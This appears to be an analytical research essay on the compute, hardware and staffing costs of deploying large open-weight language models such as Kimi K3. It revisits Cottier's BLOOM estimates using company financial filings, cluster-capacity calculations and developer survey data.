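On these figures, buying H200s becomes cheaper than renting them after about 20 months of continuous use. In practice it would take longer, because the rent covers more than the chips. Renting is the better choice for a project that lasts a few months or leaves the chips idle most of the day.

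The owner's threshold of 43 billion tokens a year is about 117 million a day. If an answer averages 2,000 tokens, including the reasoning that K3 writes before it replies, that is 58,000 answers a day. Few organisations need this much for their own staff, but a company that sells K3 to others or runs AI agents around the clock might.

Whether self-hosting pays can also depend on how fast the chips are. Reaching the threshold of 43 billion tokens a year takes 1,350 tokens a second nonstop, or 21 per chip. Four copies of the sixteen-H200 set-up described above, at 147 tokens a second each, would produce only 18.5 billion a year, less than half the threshold. H200s can produce more than they did in that test, where output was still rising at 54 requests. At the speeds that Umans AI measured with sixteen requests, 64 B200s would produce about 46 billion tokens a year and just break even, if they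 cost no more than the estimate assumes. The same number of B300s would produce 139 billion, worth $2.1 million a year at Moonshot's price. B300s cost more to buy, but Umans AI puts their market rate at only about 1.4 times that of B200s, for three times the output.

Including prompts favours the owner, because Moonshot also charges $3 per million input tokens, or $0.30 per million for text its servers have recently processed and cached. Umans AI's test requests had 8,192 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens. At that ratio and without caching, an API customer would pay about $40 per million output tokens, including the accompanying prompts, and the owner's threshold would fall to 16 billion output tokens a year. Moonshot reports that its cache handles more than 90% of input in coding work. At exactly 90%, the customer would pay just under $20 and the threshold would be about 32 billion.

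The calculation leaves out servers, networking, cooling, floor space, interest on the purchase price, repairs and staff, all of which would raise the threshold. Every extra $150,000 a year raises it by 10 billion output tokens. Electricity is a minor cost by comparison, and doubling its price would add less than 3 billion.

The calculation also assumes that both the model and the API price will stay competitive for four years. Anyone may download K3, so hosts compete to serve it and could undercut Moonshot, although 快刀青衣 notes that the licence sets extra terms for services above a certain size. Better models may also need more hardware. Moonshot AI's *Deploy Guidance* shows the earlier Kimi K2.6 running on a single H200 server, so an organisation that bought one for K2.6 would have needed a second to run K3. However, an owner can use the chips for other models or sell them.

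Self-hosting K3 is therefore harder to justify on cost than self-hosting BLOOM was. A renter in 2022 needed to use only a small part of a server's estimated capacity to beat OpenAI's price, while a K3 host may have to keep dozens of chips busy day and night to beat Moonshot's. Much of the difference comes from the API price, since $15 per million tokens buys a far larger and more capable model than $20 did in 2022. Organisations with confidential data may still choose to host the model themselves below the break-even point and accept the extra cost for the sake of privacy.

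### Mistakes in reading hardware claims

Hardware that can load a model may not be able to serve it efficiently. Umans AI had K3 running on sixteen B200s within a day of its release, and the set-up could handle prompts of a million tokens. But it could safely serve only two AI agents at once. When the company tried four and eight, the memory filled up and the requests stopped making progress. The company later divided the model among the same chips in a different way, which made room for about 150 sessions of 150,000 tokens each, so the initial limit was due to the software as well as the hardware.

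A private copy of K3 can run on eight B300s. A policy analyst who makes the opposite mistake and treats Moonshot's 64 accelerators as the minimum will overlook everyone who could run a copy on eight.

Claims that a large model runs on modest hardware often depend on compressing the weights, which can make the model worse. 快刀青衣 mentions that an extremely compressed version of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 just about runs on a top-end Mac Studio. Compressing K3 to 2 bits per parameter would shrink it to roughly 700 GB, small enough to fit on a single B200 server. But the quality results reported for the original would no longer apply, and the owner would have to test the compressed version.

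The 4-bit weights that Moonshot released differ because the company trained K3 to work at that precision during the later stages of training. When the vLLM team ran these weights on its own software, K3 scored 93.9% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with the 93.5% that Moonshot reported. Reducing the precision of the working memory can also affect accuracy. The SGLang guide lists ways to do this to save memory and tells operators to check accuracy again afterwards. Even at full precision, serving software can introduce errors that are hard to notice. LMSYS found that an early version of its speculative decoding let K3's internal record drift while every output still looked correct.

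Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Hyperstack needed a complete copy of K3 on each of its four servers, so a single deployment accounted for four downloads and 6.24 terabytes of traffic. For BLOOM, Cottier extrapolated from one month's figure to about 45,000 downloads in the first three months, but guessed that only 10 to 1,000 people had learned to run the model independently and did so. Downloads can also understate use, since a hosting company may download the weights once and serve thousands of customers.

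## Costing a deployment large enough to matter

One running copy is seldom enough to have a large effect, so the cost of a deployment is the price of a copy multiplied by the number of copies a serious use would need. Cottier based that number on the "largest viable deployment", which is the deployment with the highest volume of output that at least one actor could already produce and would find worth the cost.

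### Two scenarios from 2022

One of his scenarios was an automated disinformation campaign that produces as much text as 1% of Twitter. He estimated that Twitter carries 670 million tweets a day, so the campaign would publish 6.7 million. Running BLOOM on rented chips to write them would cost $450 a day (90% interval $240 to $720), or about $160,000 a year. Each server costs $240 a day, so the campaign would need about two. The same text from OpenAI's API would have cost $1.9 million a year, if OpenAI had allowed it.

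Ben Buchanan and colleagues estimated in 2021 that producing this volume of text would take hundreds of copies of GPT-3 and cost tens of millions of dollars a year, around a hundred times Cottier's figure. Cottier traced a factor of about twelve to their assumptions. They used an older chip with a third of the speed and less than half the memory, and they seem to have stored the weights at 32 bits instead of 16. They also assumed that the campaign would buy its hardware. A sizeable gap remains unexplained, so cost estimates for even a simple deployment should have wide error bars.

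The other scenario was a coding assistant of GPT-3's size that makes a million programmers between 1% and 10% more productive. Cottier estimated that its compute would cost $2 million a year, with a 90% interval of $260,000 to $8.4 million. He didn't establish that a model of that size could do either job well, though he thought the coding assistant was plausible because OpenAI was already marketing a smaller model for coding.

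Combining the scenarios gave $1.3 million, or 12% of the $13 million he thought a GPT-3 replica would cost to develop. He had also found two articles claiming that inference makes up 80% to 90% of the cost of machine learning, which would mean that deployment costs four to nine times as much as training. But the articles gave little reasoning, and their sources seemed to have an incentive to give high figures. He therefore raised his estimate for the largest deployment worth having only to 20% of the development cost, with a 90% interval of 10% to 68%.

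The weak point of Cottier's estimate is the size of the coding scenario, which is probably much smaller than the largest viable deployment as he defines it. A programmer who earns $100,000 and gets 1% more done adds roughly $1,000 of value a year, so a million of them add $1 billion. Cottier's operator spends $2 million to obtain this, or $2 per programmer. An operator with returns like that would keep expanding by adding users, generating longer answers and using a bigger model. Cottier chose a large number of users by hand and did not test how far the deployment could grow before further use stopped being worthwhile.

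### The correction of February 2023

Cottier reached a similar conclusion within three months, in the correction that put deployment costs well above development costs for the most commercially successful models. He still thought the cost estimates for the two specific scenarios might be fairly accurate.

Three sources changed his mind. Facebook reported dividing the power capacity of its AI infrastructure roughly 10:20:70 between experimentation, training and inference. Google reported that inference took about three fifths of the energy it used for machine learning in each of three years, and that the other two fifths included research and development. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry analysis firm, wrote that ChatGPT's inference cost more every week than its training had.

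Facebook's figures imply that inference took 2.3 times as much power as everything else, and Google's imply 1.5 times as much energy. Both are far from one fifth. But most of this inference came from systems that rank posts, choose advertisements and answer searches for billions of people, and these systems are small and cheap to train compared with a large language model. Power and energy are also imperfect measures of compute, as Cottier acknowledged. SemiAnalysis did write about a language model, but compared the cost of serving it with the cost of training alone, which leaves out most of what a company spends on research.

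### The accounts of four companies

Language-model companies have since disclosed enough to test both of Cottier's positions. Anthropic filed a prospectus for its initial public offering in October 2026 and updated it on November 2 with *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company doesn't publish a simple split between research and serving, but outsiders can estimate one from its reported costs, as Tom's Hardware does in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

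In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's "cost of revenue", which is mainly the cost of running its Claude models for paying customers, was $2.38 billion. Serving those customers therefore took at most 27% of its $8.95 billion compute bill, compared with at most 44% a year earlier. Tom's Hardware puts the cost of free access to Claude at no more than another $640 million. The cost of deployment should include serving free users, since a model can affect people whether or not they pay, and adding them raises the maximum share to 34%.

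Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. It took figures for MiniMax and Z.ai from the documents the two companies published when they listed their shares.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Serving users | Serving as share of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | first half of 2025 | at least $1.20 billion | at most $1.14 billion | at most 49% |
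| Anthropic | first half of 2026 | at least $5.93 billion | at most $3.02 billion | at most 34% |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

Research cost more than serving in every row. This contradicts the 2023 correction as Cottier worded it, at least if "development" means everything a company spends on research in the same period. But his 2022 estimate, 20% of the cost of development, was too low for every company here except Z.ai. Serving cost 36% as much as research at OpenAI and, in 2026, up to 51% as much at Anthropic.

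The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai leave out much of the use of their models, because both companies release open weights and whoever downloads a model pays to run it. OpenAI's figure similarly excludes what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI thinks this spending was significant but possibly less than OpenAI's own. Even if Microsoft had spent as much as OpenAI, the total would have been $3.6 billion, below the $5 billion for research.

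The amounts are also approximate. MiniMax's $142 million for nine months is slightly more than the $141 million that Denain and Wu used for the twelve months containing them, so the two analyses must define research compute differently. A discrepancy of that kind could change MiniMax's share by several percentage points, but serving would still be the smaller item.

### How both claims can be right

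"Development" can mean the final training runs, all the work behind the released models, or a company's entire research programme. OpenAI's spending on inference in 2024 was nearly four times its spending on final training runs, but little more than a third of its spending on research compute. SemiAnalysis compared deployment with training runs and concluded that deployment costs dominate, but a comparison with the research budget leads to the opposite conclusion.

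The most relevant figure for Cottier's question is the cost of all the work behind the released models. He estimated that developing GPT-3, including trial and error, cost OpenAI about four times as much as the final training run. The same ratio would put the development of OpenAI's 2024 models at $1.9 billion, almost exactly what the company spent serving users that year. The other $3 billion or so of research compute would then have gone to basic research and to models released later or never. The ratio comes from one much older model, so the close match is partly luck, but it makes rough equality between development and serving costs a better guess than either a fifth or "much larger".

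Timing matters just as much, because a company whose spending multiplies every year is always doing research for bigger models than it currently serves. Anthropic's research in the first half of 2025 cost at least $1.20 billion, and serving its models a year later, in the first half of 2026, cost up to $3.02 billion, or 2.5 times as much. With a six-month delay, the two costs are nearly equal. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's research cost $4.1 billion in 2025, which leaves about $2.9 billion for the second half of the year. With no delay, serving costs half as much as research. Six months seems the most reasonable choice, because a model usually appears a few months after the company pays for the work and then stays in use for some months more. A steadily growing company can therefore spend most of its compute on research every year, even though each generation of models eventually costs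 about as much to serve as to create.

The accounting split between research and deployment is also less useful for this question than for investors. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's research costs include its internal use of Claude. When Claude writes code or runs experiments for Anthropic's staff, the chips are doing inference for work that may matter a great deal. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company warned in its amended filing that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. If AI's first transformative effect is to speed up research inside a laboratory, the accounts will record the cost of that deployment as research. The 34% for serving would then be a poor measure of how much of the company's compute goes to uses with large effects.

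### Chips that customers would have used

A serving bill shows how much compute a company used to serve its customers, which can be less than they wanted to buy. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". Moonshot reportedly paused new Kimi subscriptions in July 2026, the month it released Kimi K3, which suggests that demand exceeded its available compute too.

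Anthropic could have served more people by doing less research. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that the company manages its chips as a single pool and assigns them wherever it considers them most productive. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides. The blogger Zvi, who read the original prospectus closely, thinks the core of Anthropic's business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A company that believes this has reason to put research ahead of some paying customers.

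Greater efficiency also kept serving costs down. Anthropic's serving costs rose about 2.3-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its revenue rose 14-fold. Some of this difference may reflect higher-priced products, but serving also became cheaper and continued to do so. In September 2026, Opus 5.5 cost customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, because its price was lower and it was more efficient. A very large deployment can therefore have a small serving bill, and the fall in the serving share from 49% to 34% doesn't mean that people used Claude less.

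Cottier's definition requires that a deployment be possible for some actor and worth its cost. During the shortage, Anthropic's unserved customers were willing to pay, so more deployment would have been worthwhile, but the company lacked the chips or preferred to use them for something else. Actual spending on serving is therefore a lower bound on the cost of the largest worthwhile deployment.

In the third quarter of 2026, a rich company could still expand quickly by paying more for chips. About $5.0 billion of Anthropic's $9.9 billion compute bill that quarter went on capacity under short-term commitments. The company said this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). An actor with a copied model and a modest budget would have to bid for the same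 chips against companies like Anthropic.

### How much work a training cluster could support

Another way to size a deployment is to ask what the developer's own chips could do once training ends. Each token takes about 6 operations per active parameter in training and about 2 in output, so the compute of the final run would yield

output tokens = (6 × active parameters × training tokens) ÷ (2 × active parameters) = 3 × training tokens.

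Adding parameters raises the costs of training and running a model in the same proportion, so the ratio of the two costs depends only on the amount of training data.

In the earlier training example, ten thousand H800 chips processed 36 trillion tokens in about 105 days. In another 105 days at the same utilisation, they could produce 108 trillion output tokens, or about 12 million a second.

To convert tokens into work, we must also assume that an AI agent (a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps) writes 50 tokens a second and achieves as much in an hour as a person does. A working year of 2,000 hours then takes 360 million tokens, and the cluster could do 300,000 working years in 105 days by running about 238,000 agents at once, around the clock. A million full-time employees would work about the same number of hours in that period.

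This reasoning is the basis for a well-known argument about how suddenly advanced AI might arrive. Karnofsky wrote in 2022 that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. His number is far higher mainly because he assumed a much larger training run. The argument implies that the developer already controls enough chips for an enormous deployment on the day training finishes.

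Real services do much less work than the formula predicts. Agents read far more than they write, and reading a token takes about as many operations as writing one. In Umans AI's tests of K3, there were about eight prompt tokens for each output token. At that ratio, the cluster could do only about 33,000 years of work if the servers had to process every prompt in full. Caching 90% of the prompt text would raise that to 165,000 years.

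Utilisation makes an even larger difference. The formula gives 1,190 output tokens a second per chip because it assumes chips run as efficiently as they do in training. Umans AI measured 69 output tokens a second on a B300 and 23 on a B200, both newer chips than the H800.

| Assumption for 10,000 chips | Agents at once | Years of work in 105 days |
|---|---|---|
| Training-level efficiency, output tokens only | 238,000 | 300,000 |
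| Prompts included, 90% cached | 131,000 | 165,000 |
| Prompts included, no caching | 26,000 | 33,000 |
| 69 output tokens a second per chip | 14,000 | 17,000 |
| 23 output tokens a second per chip | 4,600 | 5,800 |

The lower rows come from a small company's first days with a new model, and a large host with hundreds of simultaneous requests should do better. But the table omits some of the large host's problems. Demand falls at night, so some chips sit idle unless customers leave agents running. Long conversations fill up memory before the chips reach their maximum speed, and agents make mistakes and repeat work. The weakest assumption here is that an hour of an agent's time equals an hour of a person's, and more tokens won't help with a task that the model can't do.

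Other considerations raise the estimate. The chips remain useful for several years after a 105-day run. A frontier developer also has many more chips than one final run uses, since final runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute. A company that switched its whole research fleet to inference could multiply every row of the table by about ten, but it would have to stop its research.

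Cottier also argued in 2022 that developers are in the best position to deploy their models because they can reuse the compute from training. The calculation supports him, but the advantage depends on whether the developer owns its chips. A developer that owns its cluster has already paid for the chips a large deployment needs by the time the model exists. One that rented a cluster for three months must keep paying rent to deploy the model, and an outsider who copies the weights gets none of this capacity.

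### Why developers may balance the two costs

There may be a reason that creating a generation of models costs roughly as much as serving it. Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI in 2024, argued that a developer should spend comparable amounts on training and inference if more of one can make up for less of the other. A company can train a smaller model on more data, which raises the cost of training but lowers the cost of each answer. Or it can spend less on training and reach the same quality by letting the model think for longer or make several attempts at each question.

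The result follows from a short calculation. Let *T* be the cost of training, *n* the number of tasks the model will perform, and *i* the cost of inference per task, so that the total is *T* + *n* × *i*. Suppose that the developer can keep quality constant while cutting inference per task by 1%, provided it spends *k*% more on training. This saves 1% of *n* × *i* and costs *k*% of *T*. The developer should go on making such changes until the saving equals the cost, which happens when

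*n* × *i* = *k* × *T*.

If the trade is one for one, *k* is 1 and the best plan is to spend equally on training and inference. A company that planned to spend $100 million on training and $900 million on inference could save about $90 million on inference by spending another $10 million on training.

Erdil compared this with OpenAI's position in early 2024. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said that OpenAI was generating about 100 billion words a day. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 133 billion tokens a day, or 49 trillion a year. If a model trains on about 10 trillion tokens, and each takes three times as much compute as an output token, then the training run takes as much compute as generating 30 trillion output tokens. A year's output would then take a similar amount of compute to the training run, about 1.6 times as much.

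The argument has limits. The trade is possible only over a certain range, since no amount of inference compute makes a tiny model equal to a frontier one. Nobody knows *k* precisely, and it differs between tasks, because extra attempts help more where the user can check the answer. Developers also have to choose a model's size before they know how popular it will be. Finally, it isn't clear which research costs belong in *T*. In 2024, OpenAI used nearly four times as much compute for inference as for final training runs, but only about a third as much as for research. A ratio of 1 lies between these two figures, but neither confirms it.

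Still, the argument explains why both the 2022 ratio ("a fifth") and the 2023 ratio ("much larger") would be unstable. If serving a model costs far more than training it, the developer has reason to spend more on training next time. If serving costs far less, the developer has spent too much on training for the amount the model is used. On this reasoning, a very expensive training run makes commercial sense only for a company that expects a very expensive deployment. The incentive is weaker for a developer that gives its weights away, since others pay for much of the inference.

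### Models that think for a long time

Users can now choose how much inference compute to use on a task. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it often does better when it writes more of them. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles. Raising the score to 87.5% took 172 times as much compute.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that if a system reaches human level only by using enormous amounts of inference, its first version may cost more per hour than the people it could replace, and its developer can run far fewer copies at once. Stealing the weights is then worth less, because the thief also needs enough chips to run the model at full strength. Releasing the weights also does less for recipients who lack those chips.

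In the cluster example, an agent that needed 100 times as many tokens for the same work would reduce 300,000 years of work to 3,000. Under the less favourable serving assumptions, only 58 to 170 years would remain. That might be enough for a few decisive scientific projects, but not for taking over most office work. The minimum deployment also rises, because an actor who could afford an ordinary answer may not be able to afford the model's best one.

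Ord also pointed out that developers can use the extra inference during training instead. They have a model reason at length, then train the next version to reach the same results with less reasoning. The expense becomes part of the cost of building the model, and every later user benefits. A new ability may then be expensive to use at first and much cheaper one model later, so the barrier Ord described could be high for only a short time. How long it lasts would depend on how well the developer can train the long reasoning into the model. This seems easiest for tasks with answers that a computer can check, and harder for open-ended work.

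### Paying up front and growing in steps

Cottier's argument that a developer must pay up front while a deployer can expand gradually still holds after his correction, and it fits the disinformation campaign he describes well. The operator can start with one server and stop on any day without losing what the campaign has already achieved. However, a developer who runs out of money can save the partly trained model and resume later, so training is not strictly all or nothing.

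Anthropic's deployment has also grown in enormous steps, so no investor had to provide $40 billion before the company could serve its first customer. Its spending on compute and infrastructure, including research, rose from $433 million in 2023 to a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

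Short-term compute is flexible but expensive, and it was one of the main reasons Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Committing years ahead is cheaper. By the time of the amended filing, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. It expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030 and $69.8 billion within twelve months of September 2026.

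Most of these contracts are difficult to leave. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon at least $110 billion each over seven to ten years, whether or not it uses the capacity. But either side can cancel Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI for Nvidia chips on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything, more than twice Anthropic's annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

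A large deployer therefore also has to bet on future demand. Unlike with a training run, it mostly pays for capacity as the capacity arrives, and it can use the chips for any model. If customers lose interest in one version of Claude, Anthropic can use the chips to run another or do research, but it can't recover the compute used in a failed training run. Cottier's argument applies to these commitments, but less strongly than his word "smoothly" suggests. It is strongest for small and medium deployments, which an operator can run on servers rented by the hour.

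It fails when a use produces no benefit below a very large scale. Suppose a transformative use needs a million agents at once, each writing 50 tokens a second. At Umans AI's 69 tokens a second per B300, this would take about 725,000 chips. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, they would cost $25 billion a year, well over half of Anthropic's current rate of spending on compute. At the efficiency of the training formula, 42,000 chips would be enough, and they would cost $1.5 billion a year at the same hourly price. A frontier research programme uses several billion dollars of compute a year, so deployment could cost less than research or far more, depending on how efficiently the operator serves the model.

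Whether the operator must find the $25 billion in advance depends on whether the agents are useful individually or only together. The sum is about $25,000 per agent for a year of continuous work. If each agent earns more than it costs from its first day, as an assistant to an accountant or a programmer might, the operator can start with a hundred and buy more chips with the proceeds. If the benefit appears only when all million work together, someone has to pay for the whole fleet before knowing whether it works. This could be true of a defence system that must watch every important network at once, or a planning system that is useful only if it covers an entire economy.

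A shortage of chips can prevent a deployer from growing gradually, even if each step would pay for itself. Anthropic links the recent rise in its revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. A deployer that finds today that it needs ten times as many chips may have to wait about that long or pay the premium for short-term capacity. In a contest won by whoever reaches a certain scale first, such as a military one, that delay could matter more than the price.

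## Counting the people and organisation needed

An actor that can afford the chips for a model still needs skilled people to use them. At least four separate skills matter: training a frontier model, running one copy of a finished model, serving it reliably to many users, and fitting it into an organisation's work. Some of these skills are much rarer or much easier to buy than others, so a single count of "AI experts" is a poor guide to who could deploy a model.

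### How to count each skill

A count of the people who can train a frontier model can start from the engineers credited on published models, because having helped to train one is the best evidence of that ability. But the count has to separate those who ran the training from other contributors. More than a thousand researchers took part in the collaboration that produced BLOOM, but few of them can have run the training, which occupied 384 A100 chips for three and a half months, according to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*. Cottier counted only 73 "infrastructure engineers" across his case studies.

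A training team can be very small. Eight people built Galactica, a scientific language model that Meta released in November 2022. One of them, quoted in Willison (2023), recalled that other language-model teams were about ten times as large. The same person said the Galactica team was overstretched and put a demonstration online without proper checks. The team could train a large model but didn't have enough people to launch it well.

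A timed test is the natural way to estimate how many people can run one copy of a model. Each engineer in a sample gets the weights and a rented server, and the tester counts how many get answers out of the model by a deadline. The ability to serve many users is harder to test in an afternoon because many faults appear only under load. Umans AI's first K3 set-up, for example, ran out of memory with four agents at work. For this ability, it makes more sense to count the engineers or companies that have kept a model in service for months.

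The last skill belongs to organisations more than to individuals. A hospital may employ excellent engineers and still be unable to change how its wards work. Researchers can count how many organisations turn a trial into routine use, and how many of those gain anything from it, but only once it has happened, which is too late to predict who will succeed.

### The 2022 count of people who could run BLOOM

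Cottier had no timed test, so he estimated from population statistics. He assumed that running BLOOM on a rented server would take one computer science graduate from the top 1%, who had passed a course on language processing with deep learning and could spend three months full-time on the problem. The United States had about 2 million computer science graduates in its workforce and 335 million inhabitants. Scaling up to a world population of 8 billion gives 48 million graduates, and then

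48 million × 1% × 1% ≈ 4,800 people,

which he rounded to 5,000.

The first 1% selects the top graduates. The second is the share of them who know enough machine learning, and it multiplies two guesses, that 10% had studied the subject and that 10% of those still remembered enough. Cottier gave a 90% interval of 100 to 45,000. He set the lower end just above his 73 infrastructure engineers and took the upper end from his estimate of BLOOM's downloads, since he found it implausible that more people could run the model than had downloaded it.

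The number of downloads can put an upper limit on how many people ran BLOOM, but not on how many could have run it. Most people who could run a model have no reason to download it.

The other steps could make the estimate too high or too low. Computer science graduates are probably less common in most countries than in the United States, so 48 million is probably too high. But the calculation leaves out people without the degree, such as physicists and self-taught programmers. Cottier was confident only that top computer science graduates made up more than 20% of the people who could run BLOOM, so the total could be as high as 25,000 even if his other guesses were right.

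### Five hours and ten dollars

A reader, lovetheusers, replied that 5,000 seemed a serious underestimate. The reader had run the 120-billion-parameter Galactica with Hugging Face's software, which took about five hours and $10. BLOOM used the same software, so it should have been about as easy to run.

Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, a hundred times what the reader needed. One success by someone who may already have known the tools isn't enough to produce a new count, but it suggests that Cottier's requirement was far too strict. If the top 10% of graduates could do the job instead of the top 1%, and 10% of them knew enough machine learning, the same calculation would give 480,000 people. No data supported either percentage, and changing both tenfold changes the answer a hundredfold.

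People guessing how much skill a task requires tend to imagine solving the problem themselves, when the people who do it use a solution somebody else has packaged. Once one good engineer has published working code, others only need to follow instructions. A skill estimate is therefore worth little without a few timed attempts, and it needs a date because a single software release can make it obsolete.

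The reader also pointed out that far fewer people both feel capable of running such a model and want to. This smaller group is the relevant one for assessing misuse. Cost narrows it further, though perhaps less than Cottier thought. He estimated that only tens to hundreds of individuals could afford to run BLOOM for a year, which would cost about $90,000. The reader replied that many software engineers take home $190,000 or more.

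### Teams for a large deployment

In his 2022 analysis, Cottier guessed that the two large deployments, a disinformation campaign and a coding assistant, would need teams of 10 and 20 people. Each team would include five machine-learning engineers who knew how to run a language model across several GPUs. The rest would be software developers, five for the campaign and 15 for the coding assistant, because a service with a million users takes more infrastructure and maintenance than a set of automated accounts.

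He assumed annual salaries of $100,000 and three months of work, which comes to $250,000 for the campaign and $500,000 for the coding assistant. People would cost more than the campaign's $160,000 of compute, but only a quarter as much as the coding assistant's $2 million of compute. Three months may be enough to set up a service, but someone has to keep it working afterwards. If all 20 people working on the coding assistant stayed for the year, they would cost as much as its compute.

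Cottier later compared the larger team with the one behind GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant already on the market. A search of LinkedIn profiles found 12 engineers who seemed to be working on it, four in machine learning or research. He thought the search had probably missed some people and treated the result as weak evidence, but it still makes a team of dozens more plausible than a team of hundreds.

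He expected machine-learning engineers to be the bottleneck because they are scarcer than other software engineers. He also reasoned that anyone able to train a model can run one, because training involves running the model on the training data. This is true of a single copy, but the developer survey discussed below suggests that the difficulty of larger deployments lies more in maintenance, security and hosting. These are ordinary software tasks that even a skilled training team may never have done.

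### Software, hosts and models in place of skill

Free software now does much of the skilled work of serving a model. vLLM and SGLang split a model across chips and batch requests, which operators once had to program themselves. The payments company Stripe used vLLM to serve open models and cut its inference costs by 73%, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026). It handles 50 million requests a day on a third of the GPUs it used before. Stripe has strong engineers, but they didn't have to invent the method.

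An actor can also leave the work to a hosting company. When Moonshot released K3's weights, Fireworks, Together AI, Nebius, Baseten and DigitalOcean supported the model on the same day, and Huawei announced support on its Ascend chips. 张 (2026), in *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*, observed that hosting and cloud companies were the first to make real use of the model, and concluded that it was open to such businesses more than to individuals. That is a fair description of who can run the model, but a few dozen skilled teams can run it for everyone else if they are willing to.

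AI models are the newest substitute. Coding agents can write serving code, run it, read the error messages and try again, and they can tune it for speed. The work suits them because a computer can easily check whether the server answers and how many tokens it produces per second. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives K3 a score of 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents working at a command line, half a point behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mozilla also judges that both open and closed models can handle software tasks that take a person less than eight hours. The reader's job in 2022 took five. Today a novice could hand much of it to an agent, but might not notice a subtle fault of the kind LMSYS found, where the output still looked correct.

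These substitutes all help less with training a frontier model than with deploying one. Published code and coding agents are still useful, but a developer can't test a training method at full scale without paying for the run, and no hosting company rents out a ready-made frontier training team by the hour.

### What AI companies spend on people

The accounts that Epoch AI collected give staff costs alongside compute. They include payments in shares.

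| Company | Period | Total expenses | Compute | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $9.7 billion | $6.8 billion (70%) | at most $2.9 billion (30%) |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $314 million | $180 million (57%) | $48 million (15%) |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $312 million | $192 million (62%) | $72 million (23%) |

Anthropic's figure is an upper limit because Epoch AI couldn't separate staff costs from other costs. MiniMax spent almost four times as much on compute as on staff, and Z.ai spent nearly three times as much on compute as on staff.

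At an assumed $200,000 per person per year, MiniMax's payroll would cover about 320 people and Z.ai's about 720. These figures include salespeople and managers as well as engineers. Even so, a company that builds its own models seems to need hundreds of employees, whereas Cottier's deployments needed 10 or 20.

The table can understate how much of a barrier people are, because payroll covers only the staff a company managed to hire. A company that can't recruit the ten engineers it needs spends nothing on them, but without them its chips are of little use.

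### Why open models stall on the way into service

A survey of developers gives some idea of how much harder it is to deploy a model than to try it out. In May 2026, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. But only 51% of those who used open models had them in live service, compared with 63% of those who used closed models.

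The gap was wider at large firms. At businesses with 2 to 50 employees, the production rates were almost equal, at 54% for closed models and 53% for open ones. At firms with more than 1,000 employees, 73% of the professional developers who used closed models had them in production, compared with 57% of those who used open models. News reports sometimes wrongly give these last two figures as the share of large firms that have adopted each kind of model.

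Large firms favour closed models in this sense even though the average difference in ability between closed and open models is small, at 3.3 percentage points in Mozilla's first edition. SlashData argues that if money or in-house expertise were the obstacle, large firms would do better with open models too. Mozilla's explanation is that large firms can buy closed models with support, managed infrastructure and installation help, while the market for such help with open models is still immature. According to Business Standard, Mozilla found that AI projects reach production 67% of the time with support from an established vendor and 33% of the time when done entirely in-house.

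The developers' complaints partly support this. Mozilla lists infrastructure or compute costs (27%), security and compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) and deployment complexity (23%) as the most common difficulties with open models. Only 17% said that the models weren't good enough. Closed models typically come with security certification, terms for handling health records and a promise not to retain data. A bank's legal department may care more about these than about a slightly higher benchmark score.

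I would still not rule out ability as a cause.

Developers who had stopped using open models were 12 points more likely to complain of weak performance than those who still used them, the largest difference that @IT reports.

A small average gap between models can also hide a large gap on a particular task. In a test of finding several facts in a million tokens of text, Mozilla reports 89% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for the open DeepSeek V4-Pro. Cost was the most common complaint, which casts doubt on the claim that money isn't the problem. The comparison between vendor-supported and in-house projects isn't controlled, and firms that pay for support may choose easier projects.

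Reaching production doesn't guarantee a benefit. Business Standard also reports Mozilla's finding that only 5% of companies' AI pilots, open or closed, currently deliver a measurable financial gain.

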